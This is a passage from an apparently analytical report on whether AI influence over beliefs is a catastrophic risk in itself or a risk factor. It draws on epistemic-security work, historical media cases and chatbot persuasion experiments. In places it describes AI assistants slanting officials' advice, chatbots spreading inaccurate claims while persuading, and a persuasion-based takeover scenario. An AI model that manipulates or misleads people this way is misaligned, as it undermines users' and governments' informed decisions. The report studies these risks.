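A condition that weakens every layer raises the overall risk by more than its effect on any single layer suggests, because the chances are multiplied together. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the three chances is 10%, so that *p* is 0.1%. If poor judgement raises one of them to 15%, *p* rises to 0.15%. If it raises all three to 15%, *p* rises to about 0.34%, more than three times the original figure.

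Prevention depends on people recognising harm and agreeing to avoid it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe "latent" risks, in which many people do damage without knowing it, as builders did with asbestos, and "commons" risks, in which people know about the damage but fail to agree to stop. Influence would prolong latent risks if it hid evidence, and worsen commons risks if it spread distrust. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise organisations to ensure that warnings of new risks reach decision-makers. In the ministry example, the record of near-accidents reaches the minister, but in an annex that she has little reason to read.

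A spreading disaster does more damage if people don't recognise the danger, can't cooperate or have too little time to respond. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list lower trust among the things that make cooperation harder. They also warn that a disaster can disable the plan for dealing with it, so a plan for a power cut shouldn't be kept only on a computer. By the same logic, a government shouldn't depend on an AI assistant to find out whether that assistant's advice is wrong.

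Resilience is probably the layer that bad judgement affects least in the short run. People on an isolated island with years of stored food can survive without a reliable news system. Over longer periods, though, a society might lose an ability it needs. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a social structure that can't adapt to new circumstances, where extinction might follow only after hundreds or thousands of years. This "capability risk" is the closest their scheme comes to treating influence as a danger in itself. But they deal only with extinction and deliberately leave out other ways humanity could lose its future, so a permanent loss of self-government that killed nobody would fall outside their formula.

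### Epistemic security

The three layers show where influence could do damage but not how often it does. Researchers on epistemic security have tried to explain how that damage would happen. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines epistemic security as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. It treats epistemic security as important because a democracy relies on those processes to act collectively in a crisis.

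CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* summarises workshops on six invented crises. In some of these, such as a global health crisis, bad information makes another disaster worse. In "epistemic babble", the disaster is the public's loss of the ability to tell truth from fiction. For each crisis, participants mapped the people trying to contain it, the adversaries trying to disrupt their efforts and the groups caught between them, then looked for points where someone could intervene.

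The same four weaknesses kept appearing: adversaries can spread falsehoods easily, people have too little attention for the information they need, closed communities reject challenges to their views, and software that selects or writes content makes sources harder to judge. A crisis response can fail even if most people believe nothing false, because people are less likely to act together when they don't share a belief about what is happening or whether the proposed remedy works.

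CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, says that misinformation and the silencing of important sources slowed the public response to COVID-19. That is plausible, but we can't tell from this how much faster the response would have been with better information. The International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* points out that modern societies can also produce and spread good information more easily than ever, and that in theory they are highly capable of a coordinated response. The weak point is people's ability to recognise good information.

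More recent workshops pay closer attention to AI. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes four scenarios that 30 experts developed in September 2025. In one, far-right extremists carry out a chemical attack, and deepfakes blaming a minority community then lead to revenge attacks and distrust of the authorities. Here influence is clearly a risk factor. In another, hostile states spend months undermining confidence in British banks. When some small but real thefts come to light, people take them as proof of a cover-up, and fabricated videos of trusted financial figures add to the panic. Customers withdraw so much money that the banking system begins to fail. The thefts are attacks in a strict sense, but customers cause nearly all the damage by choosing to withdraw their money.

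Both scenarios have milder precedents. In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent. In 2024, after an attack in Southport, official information came late, and false stories about the attacker's identity helped to start riots. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports a warning from the Alan Turing Institute's security centre that people increasingly use AI tools to spread false information after terrorist attacks and similar events. Because Metro Bank survived and the riots ended, these cases are much better evidence that influence makes other risks worse than that influence alone could cause a catastrophe.

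Most of the other evidence is expert judgement. Crest Advisory (2026) describes a British study which found that hostile groups exploit weakening trust to worsen crises. The study drew on published material, 12 interviews, two roundtables and three modelled crises. Such work can show how things might go wrong, but not how likely that is.

Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, argues that epistemic security deserves its own place among global catastrophic risks even if it isn't getting worse. She compares the level a society has with the level it needs, which rises as the crises it faces become more demanding. A society can therefore become unsafe even if its public debate stays as good as before. For example, a city might have a month to debate its response to a slow epidemic but only days for a fast one. The argument requires only that other dangers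 are growing and that societies need good collective judgement to deal with them, so it holds even if influence would not cause a catastrophe alone.

### A calculation with invented figures

A small model shows how the two effects combine. Every figure in it is invented:

- Over a decade, a severe attack has a 10% chance of happening.
- If it happens, the response fails 10% of the time under sound decision-making and 30% of the time under degraded decision-making. A failed response means catastrophe.
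- Decision-making has a 20% chance of being degraded, whether or not an attack happens.
- If decision-making is degraded and no attack happens, bad decisions lead to catastrophe 1% of the time.

| Contribution | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, with sound decisions throughout | 0.10 × 0.10 | 1.0% |
| Extra risk because degraded decisions weaken the response | 0.20 × 0.10 × (0.30 − 0.10) | 0.4 points |
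| Influence alone | 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.01 | 0.18 points |
| Total | | 1.58% |

On these figures, influence matters mainly as a risk factor. Its amplifying effect is more than twice as large as its direct effect, and both are smaller than the basic risk of attack. But the ranking depends heavily on the 1% figure:

| Chance that degraded decisions lead to catastrophe without an attack | Influence alone | Ranking |
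|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.018 points | Far below the amplifying effect |
| 1% | 0.18 points | Below the amplifying effect |
| 2.2% | 0.4 points | About equal to the amplifying effect |
| 5.6% | 1.0 points | About equal to the basic attack risk |
| 10% | 1.8 points | Larger than both of the others together |

Someone convinced by the arguments about irreversible change might choose 10%, while someone who expects elections, courts and newspapers to correct mistakes might choose 0.1%. They could agree about everything else and still disagree about which danger is greatest.

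Nobody can measure the 1% figure. Even the earlier steps are hard to measure. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* distinguishes the effort behind a campaign, people's exposure to it and its effect on them, and uses the word "estimating" because the data and methods are too weak for measurement. The 1% figure also depends on changed beliefs leading to bad decisions, and on those decisions leading to catastrophe.

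The 20% figure matters less for the comparison because it multiplies both of influence's effects equally, so changing it doesn't change which is larger. It does affect how much of the added risk is due to AI, since party loyalty, poor local news or incompetent leaders can also cause bad decisions. If AI accounts for only a quarter of the 20%, it adds about 0.15 points in total instead of 0.58.

The model may also understate the amplifying effect because it assumes that bad judgement weakens only the response. Poor decisions could make attacks more likely too, as in the earlier case of terrorists exploiting missing laboratory inspections. If poor decisions raise the chance of an attack from 10% to 15%, the amplifying effect grows from 0.4 to 0.7 points.

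### Resilience as the remedy

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that figures like these should not guide policy because estimates of AI risk lack any proper basis. A car insurer can count past accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but forecasters of AI risk have neither similar past events nor a precise model. They therefore give personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

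They call a risk "speculative" if we don't know whether its true size is zero and further research might tell us. They apply the word to catastrophic misalignment, but it fits the 1% figure just as well. The possibility that influence makes other risks worse seems less speculative, because societies have already handled real emergencies badly while false information was spreading.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with earlier technologies that changed society over decades, and they don't expect a superintelligent system to escape control. They list the erosion of trust, the pollution of the information environment and democratic backsliding among AI's "systemic" risks, which come from people and organisations using AI for their own interests. They consider these risks unlikely to be existential but, if AI is a normal technology, far more important than the catastrophic ones.

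Their remedy is resilience, in a broader sense than the third layer of defence. A society should act before harm occurs so that shocks do less damage. They group the measures roughly as follows:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to govern AI, for example through research, transparency rules and technical expertise in government;
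- setting up early warnings, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers;
- encouraging competition, open models and several independent regulators.

They expect the first three groups to help, whatever AI turns out to be. The last group could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they recommend it more cautiously.

One way resilience suits the problem of influence is that it avoids dependence on a single model. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would leave many applications dependent on the same model, so that one flaw would affect them all. They compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country whose ministries all consulted one assistant would have a similar weakness. If they used several assistants from rival suppliers, officials could at least notice when the briefings differed.

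The best reply is that resilience depends on people noticing harm and agreeing on a remedy, and influence can damage both abilities. Officials who had received slanted advice for ten years might wrongly believe that their policies had worked, whereas everyone notices a power cut. Kasirzadeh includes the erosion of resilience in her accumulative hypothesis. Narayanan and Kapoor object that her account still relies largely on attackers, whereas they are concerned with ordinary commercial behaviour. Their objection doesn't answer the reply, because ordinary commercial behaviour could also erode resilience.

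Their discussion of social media supports it. They accept that market forces arguably failed to align companies' revenues with the public good, that regulators acted slowly, and that researchers still dispute which harms the platforms caused. Of their examples, social media most resembles AI influence, and they find its problems the hardest to correct.

They also expect organisations to test an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Such testing would catch a shopping robot that ignores traffic laws. It would be less effective against the kind of assistant Barnes described, which would pass those early tests.

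In a follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against extraordinary government intervention in AI. According to the blogger Stephen Downes, who disagrees with them, they object that such intervention restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses normal government. The last objection assumes that normal government still works well enough to rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to recognise this, since the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) quotes them saying that better policymaking is important "for the democratic process to work more generally".

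The reply succeeds against a plan to wait for harm and then correct it. It is weaker against measures that a society takes while its judgement is still sound, such as supporting independent newspapers, keeping rival sources of advice and protecting officials who report problems. These are resilience measures too, and most are on Narayanan and Kapoor's own list. The reply also does not show that judgement will deteriorate far enough to prevent recovery.

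People can also support resilience without accepting that AI is a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual early effects don't prove that AI will keep resembling past inventions, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right for other reasons. A legal review in Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes, so supporting resilience doesn't rule out direct limits on manipulation.

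### One category or two

Risk analysts could include influence in their estimates for attacks, pandemics and wars, or list it separately. Listing it separately can lead to double counting. Suppose, using the figures above, that one government office studies attacks and another studies influence. The first reports a risk of 1.4%, which already includes responses that fail because of bad decisions. The second reports everything that influence adds, which is 0.58 percentage points. Adding the two gives 1.98%, but the true total is 1.58%, because both offices counted the amplifying effect.

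Another reason to treat influence and other risks together is that some defences work against both. Hospitals and vaccine stocks save lives whether or not the government was misled, and whistleblowers can expose a rigged briefing as well as a weapons plot. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point about bioterrorism, which they think is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, even if terrorists find AI useful. They want governments to strengthen existing defences without relabelling the problem. The same reasoning could apply to AI influence, since propaganda and bad advice also predate AI.

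Yet slanted advice often has no specialists responsible for it, as biological weapons do. An office that prepares for epidemics may know that distrust would triple its failure rate, but it doesn't control newspapers or other ministries' AI assistants, and it might reasonably decide to spend its budget on more vaccine instead. The same distrust would hamper the offices that deal with cyberattacks, floods and wars. If five offices each faced an extra 0.4 points of risk, the total would be about 2 points, but each office would see only its own share. Nobody's estimate would include the 0.18 points from influence alone, because no attack would draw attention to that risk. An AI company can leave a similar gap, and OpenAI has removed persuasion from the risks its main safety framework tracks.

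Seger wants governments to include threats to information in their emergency planning, which would give someone this responsibility. But an office with this responsibility could also do harm. Seger, Avin and colleagues suggest exploring certificates for trustworthy sources and penalties for knowingly spreading false information, and a government could use either against its critics. The office would be safer if it audited only the advice that officials receive, not what the public reads, but it would then do little about panics like the one in the banking scenario.

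Governments can assign responsibility without counting anything twice. Each office could estimate its own risk assuming that decisions are sound, and another office could report what influence adds. In the example, the attack office would report 1.0%, and the influence office would report 0.4 points for weaker responses and 0.18 for influence alone, for a correct total of 1.58%. Even if the 1% figure behind the 0.18 points were really zero, the influence office would still be responsible for the 0.4 points. The claim that influence is a catastrophic risk in itself, however, depends entirely on that 1% figure being high enough to matter.

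## What past mass media and faulty intelligence did to collective decisions

Nobody has recorded a catastrophe that AI caused through influence, so the 1% figure can't come from counting past cases. Cases that didn't involve AI do provide evidence about some of the steps behind the figure. Economists have measured how people behaved after hearing hostile radio in Rwanda and Nazi Germany, and after watching television that played down COVID-19. Official inquiries have traced how false intelligence reached the few people who decided to invade Iraq in 2003.

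### Accidents of reception as experiments

Comparing a station's listeners with everyone else reveals little about the station's influence, because people choose what they listen to. Someone who already hates a minority may seek out a station that insults it. Randomly choosing who receives the broadcasts could solve this, but nobody could do that with calls to murder.

A natural experiment uses an accident that assigns people to groups almost at random. FM radio needs a fairly clear line between transmitter and receiver, so a hill can leave one village without a signal while a similar village nearby receives the broadcasts. If the two villages then behave differently, the broadcasts are a likely cause. The method can fail if the hills coincide with some other cause, such as poverty or distance from a road, or if people in the village without a signal hear the station elsewhere.

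### Hate radio and the Rwandan genocide

In April 1994, unidentified attackers shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, and extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government. Within about three months, soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular radio station with close ties to the extremists, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged Hutus to kill them.

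Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate how many people took part because of the station. He predicted reception from RTLM's two transmitters with software that radio engineers use. As his measure of participation, he took the number of people whom each village's local court later prosecuted, about 510,000 nationwide. In simplified form, his model for 1,065 villages was

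log(*h*) = β*r* + controls + commune effect + error

where *h* is the number of people prosecuted in a village and *r* is the share of its area with reception. The controls include altitude and distance from the transmitter. A commune is a group of neighbouring villages, and the commune effect removes differences between one group and another. The estimate of β therefore comes from comparing villages in the same commune.

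He estimated β at about 0.5, so a village with full reception had 62–69% more participants than one with none. Most villages had poor reception, so the effect on the whole country was smaller. He attributed about 51,000 prosecutions, 10% of the total, to RTLM. The share was 29% for militia violence and 6.5% for violence by people outside organised groups. Access to radio in general doesn't seem to explain the result, because reception of the less extreme state station, Radio Rwanda, had no significant effect.

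Most of the effect on militias was indirect. Militia violence in a village rose when more people within ten kilometres could hear RTLM, and this indirect effect accounts for about 16,000 of the 22,000 militia prosecutions that Yanagizawa-Drott attributes to the station. He suggests the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited people in nearby villages face to face. The broadcasts had less effect where more Hutu household heads had been to primary school, perhaps because people who could read had access to newspapers that printed other views.

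Interviews with perpetrators suggest a smaller role for radio. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus describes a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed. About 85% of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. Straus also found that the most extreme broadcasts on record mostly date from mid-May or later, after most of the killing. He calls radio's effects marginal but real, and repeated that conclusion in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

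These answers are more compatible with the 10% estimate than they seem, because a man recruited by a neighbour might not mention radio even if the neighbour had acted on a broadcast.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. The reception data imply that the signal reached only about 20% of people, but about 34% of households owned a radio. Rwandans listened together in bars and markets, and many farmed on slopes where reception was better than at home. One militia member listened on his roof in the mornings, then told people what he had heard.

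Danning also tested whether reception helps to predict violence. He took pairs of villages that he had left out when fitting the model and checked how often it correctly predicted which had more participants. It was right for 64.4% of pairs when it included the reception data and 64.5% when it did not.

Random errors in measuring who listened would normally make the estimated effect too small, so the gap between reception and listening can't by itself explain a positive result. It could if the errors followed the terrain, for example if people in steeper areas were more likely to live in valley bottoms. The prediction test is a more serious problem for the finding, but it doesn't rule out an effect. Even if the broadcasts caused a tenth of participation, data on reception might barely improve predictions when most villages have poor reception. Danning also cites the sociologist Hollie Nyseth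 Brehm, who compared whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing, though she had earlier found that violence began sooner where coverage was better. Comparing whole communes, however, gives up the useful comparison between nearby villages whose reception differs because of hills.

The 10% figure is therefore plausible but fragile, and none of these researchers thinks that radio caused most of the genocide. Even the critics accept that some broadcasts helped killers. *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, a summary Danning wrote for his then employer, the free-speech organisation FIRE, notes that RTLM told killers where to find victims.

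The deaths in Rwanda came from an organised attack that RTLM's founders supported, so the case fails the no-attack test. The broadcasts also relied partly on fear, because they threatened Hutus who refused to take part, and militias did kill Hutus who opposed them. RTLM is therefore evidence that media can make an attack larger, but only some of that effect was persuasion.

### Who controls the station

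In Germany, political control of radio changed while the audience stayed much the same. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with better and worse access to radio. It also used subscription rates to check that a stronger signal meant more listeners, which Yanagizawa-Drott could not do for Rwanda.

While the democratic Weimar government controlled political news, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people had access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor at the end of January 1933, pro-Nazi broadcasts reversed this effect during the campaign for the last competitive election. In an earlier draft of this research, Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues found that one month of Nazi control was enough to cancel radio's earlier effect on the Nazi vote.

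Radio later helped the party enrol members and incited ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. But the effect depended on what listeners already believed. Adena and colleagues found that anti-Semitic propaganda worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and backfired where anti-Semitism had historically been low.

The Nazis became the largest party in 1932 while radio broadcasts were against them, and President Hindenburg then appointed Hitler chancellor. Radio propaganda therefore didn't bring Hitler to power. The Nazis gained control of radio by taking office, and used it to strengthen their hold. The case is good evidence that a government can quickly turn an existing medium to its own use, but weaker evidence that influence can win power by itself.

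Studies of other countries give mixed results. Danning cites research which found that people in Croatian villages with good reception of Serbian radio were more likely to support extreme nationalist parties. Another study found no link between West German television and protests in East Germany.

### Television and a virus

In early 2020, the hosts of the two most popular American cable news shows, both on Fox News, disagreed about the danger of COVID-19. Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation During a Pandemic*, report that Tucker Carlson warned viewers from early February, while Sean Hannity at first dismissed the danger and gradually changed his position from late February. Because both shows were on the same network, comparing their viewers avoids some of the differences between Fox viewers and people who watch other channels.

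*Misinformation During a Pandemic* found that counties where people watched more of Hannity's programme relative to Carlson's had more cases and deaths early in the pandemic. Hannity's viewers may have been less cautious to begin with, so the researchers looked for a chance influence on which programme people saw, and used sunset times. People tend to watch more television after dark, and the sun sets at different times in different places, so darkness favours one programme's time slot more in some counties than in others. This comparison also linked greater exposure to Hannity with more cases and deaths. The gap in cases began to close in mid-March, after Hannity had changed his tone.

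Viewers who took fewer precautions could also infect people who had never watched the programme. But the study doesn't show how many people died because of Hannity, since it compares his programme only with Carlson's, and some of the difference may come from lives that Carlson's warnings saved.

Influence was a risk factor here, because the virus caused the deaths and nobody attacked anyone. It was also partly reversible, since people could change their behaviour once the message changed. But they might not have looked for a better message themselves. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which people across the political spectrum chose opinion programmes over straight news, even when they could earn a large reward for learning the facts.

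### One source and the invasion of Iraq

In 1999, an Iraqi chemical engineer sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence officers that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans would not let American officers question him, but they passed on his claims, and a US defence agency circulated almost 100 reports based on them under the code name Curveball. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the agency never tried to establish whether he was telling the truth.

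His claims then became more authoritative at each stage. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons. The commission found that the estimate's claims about mobile laboratories rested almost entirely on Curveball. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the UN Security Council and cited four human sources. One was Curveball, and another was a defector whom American military intelligence had already judged to be a fabricator. Some CIA officers doubted Curveball too, but their doubts didn't reach Powell. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March. Investigators found no such laboratories, and in 2004 the CIA concluded that Curveball had invented his story. He told *The Guardian* in 2011 that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

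The commission also criticised the daily intelligence briefings for the president and other senior officials. Their dramatic headlines and constant repetition gave the impression of many separate reports when there were very few sources. To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose an official thinks the laboratories are as likely to exist as not, and that each report is three times as likely to appear if they do exist. One report should raise the probability to 75%. Four independent reports should raise it to about 99%, because the odds become 3⁴ to 1, or 81 to 1. If all four repeat the same informant's claim, the probability should stay at 75%.

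It is much less clear that the false intelligence caused the war. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report includes a message in which a CIA official predicted, the day before Powell's speech, that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said. In 2016, the British inquiry led by John Chilcot published a note from July 2002 in which Tony Blair told George W. Bush, "I will be with you, whatever." Curveball's story was only one part of the case for war, which included separate errors about chemical and nuclear weapons. The intelligence may have mattered more to people who still needed convincing, such as members of Congress, who authorised the use of force less than two weeks after the joint estimate appeared.

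Iraq comes closest of these cases to the example of the ministry and its slanted briefings. Officials followed recognisable procedures, most of those who passed on the claim probably believed it, and leaders with the authority to decide made the final choice. Better network security would not have helped. Chilcot said that the invasion and the instability that followed had killed at least 150,000 Iraqis by July 2009. On a strict reading, these deaths came from attacks, but Curveball carried out none of them. The checks that could have corrected the claim also worked too slowly. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no biological weapons, but the invasion went ahead before they could finish.

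### What carries over to AI

These cases don't show how often bad information leads to disaster. People study them because disasters followed, and nobody has a full count of the false reports and hateful broadcasts that led to no disaster. Each disaster also had other powerful causes, such as a civil war, a dictatorship, a virus or leaders who already favoured war.

The German evidence about control is probably the most relevant to AI. A company that runs a popular assistant could change its answers for every user with one update, much as the Nazis changed what an existing audience heard. The change might also be harder to detect, because anyone with a radio could hear Nazi broadcasts, but an assistant's answers are private and two users may never compare them.

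Radio stations had to send everyone the same message, which helps to explain why Nazi propaganda backfired in some places. An AI system could use different arguments with different people and perhaps avoid this. In Rwanda, though, local recruiters already adapted the message to people they knew. Broadcasting was already cheap (the main transmitter of the radio station RTLM had a power of only 1,000 watts), and AI could make the recruiters' kind of conversation cheap too. But a chatbot could copy the recruiters' arguments much more easily than their social pressure, because they were neighbours and officials, sometimes armed, who could threaten people or offer them a share of the loot.

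Widespread use of AI could make the problem seen in Iraq worse, because departments that share one model would be repeating a single judgement. AI could also help, since a system given all the reports on mobile laboratories might have detected how many came from one informant.

Cutting off the source would be harder. The commander of the UN force in Rwanda asked other countries to jam RTLM, but American officials declined. Jamming would have cost about $4 million, and opponents objected that it would violate free speech and Rwanda's sovereignty. Switching off an AI assistant that a government used for most of its paperwork would be much more disruptive than switching off a radio station.

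The largest difference is who carries out the decisions. RTLM's broadcasts could lead to killings only if people were willing to act, and Straus describes communities where moderates tried to stop the violence from starting. In one commune under government control, Giti, no genocide took place. Soldiers and officials could have refused to take part in the invasion of Iraq, though few did. The past cases are therefore most informative about societies that still need people's cooperation, and much less informative about the automated states described in the arguments for irreversible change.

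## Experiments on how far AI can change people's minds

Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot about tax policy, which they couldn't do with exposure to hate radio. The main experiments of this kind had more than 100,000 participants in total, most of whom spent a few minutes typing to an AI system about politics, money or health. These experiments give firmer evidence of cause and effect than studies that rely on natural variation in exposure. But they cover only an early step in any pathway to catastrophe, because someone who rates a policy differently hasn't yet made a binding decision about it.

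### Reading an effect in percentage points

In a typical persuasion experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each of them to a group at random. One group talks with a chatbot that has instructions to argue for the statement, and a control group usually talks with a chatbot about something neutral. Everyone then rates the statement again. Because chance alone determined who joined which group, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a clear difference between them probably comes from the conversation:

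effect = average final rating in the persuaded group − average final rating in the control group

If the averages are 58 and 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. Everyone might have moved by 8 points, or one person in ten might have moved by 80, so an 8-point effect doesn't mean that 8% of people would change their vote. The effect is easier to interpret when the outcome is an action. If 30 of every 100 people sign a petition after a persuasive conversation and 18 do after a neutral one, the effect is 12 points, or 12 extra signatures per 100 people.

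The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. Comparing a persuasive conversation with a neutral chat measures the conversation's full effect, while comparing it with a leaflet that argues for the same side measures only how much more the conversation persuades people than the leaflet does.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, led several of the largest studies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant in the persuaded groups talked with one of 19 language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by a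 model. Conversations with the same models had effects 41% to 52% larger than the messages did.

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to find out what raised persuasion:

| Change | Average gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 points |
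| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 points |

The small gain from personal information is surprising, since many people have feared AI propaganda that adapts to each reader. It also weakens the suggestion that AI could tailor its arguments to avoid the backlash that Nazi radio met in some places. But the models had only a few facts about each person, such as age, party and initial opinion. An assistant with years of someone's conversations would have much more information.

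The amount of information the model gave mattered most. Instructions to provide facts worked better than instructions to tell stories, appeal to people's moral values or listen sympathetically. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

AI models that made more claims also made more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims, mostly with an AI model whose ratings they compared with those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81% as accurate. When they told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

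The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Kokotajlo's argument for a takeover through persuasion depends on someone having a lasting advantage, and these results give mixed evidence about that. The researchers raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9 by choosing among its draft replies, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could probably do the same. But the largest gain in the table came from unpublished changes OpenAI made to its own model, which outsiders can't easily copy.

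One month after the conversations, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The participants were paid volunteers who could have stopped after two exchanges and still received their fee, but most continued for longer. Even so, people who sign up for surveys may have more patience for a political argument with a chatbot than people who use one for everyday tasks.

### Voters before real elections

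People's opinions about unfamiliar policies might be easier to change than their choice between well-known candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on live campaigns: the 2024 American presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

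In the American presidential experiment, 2,306 citizens first stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The chatbots had instructions to be positive, respectful and factual, and to acknowledge the voter's views, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). They slightly strengthened the views of people who already agreed with them and had a larger effect on opponents. After about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that across this research and the British experiments, opposition voters shifted by 10 points or more in many cases.

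About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Arguments about policy persuaded people more than arguments about personality. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to be truthful. A slant can therefore arise without anyone asking for it, and the unintended shift in the ministries might begin this way.

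Participants knew that the AI system would try to persuade them. That could have made them more guarded than users of a slanted assistant would be, so the measured effect might be too small. On the other hand, the researchers measured voting intention on a scale, which is much easier to shift than an actual vote, and nobody can check how participants voted.

### AI against expert human persuaders

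Effects of this size would matter less if any skilled person could match them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading AI models with people who were good at persuasion or did it for a living. The four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not learn whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy proposals:

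| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

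The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 50% more checkable claims, but their improvement in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers estimated each person's effect separately, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

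The AI models were probably more persuasive than the coached debaters because they wrote faster. They wrote about 294 words per reply and started almost at once, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI models wait about 92 seconds and write about as little as a debater, the models' lead fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12, and participants said they had learnt less and heard weaker arguments.

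This result supports part of Barnes's case for a ceiling on persuasion. The AI models don't seem to have found a way to bypass human judgement. When they had no more time and space than a person, they did about as well as a well-prepared person. But few people who want to influence the public would hold their chatbots to these limits, which a human campaign can't avoid.

Participants were poor at detecting false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied. Inaccurate claims also left participants feeling they had learnt something, just as accurate ones did.

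Most of the effect had faded by the follow-up. In September 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Nobody has shown whether regular conversations would renew the effect or build on it. Barnes had regular conversations in mind when she wrote about assistants that people consult every day.

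Human persuaders might also do better outside this experiment. They couldn't paste in prepared text, and they were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, so they lacked the standing of a friend, doctor or local official.

### From stated opinions to actions

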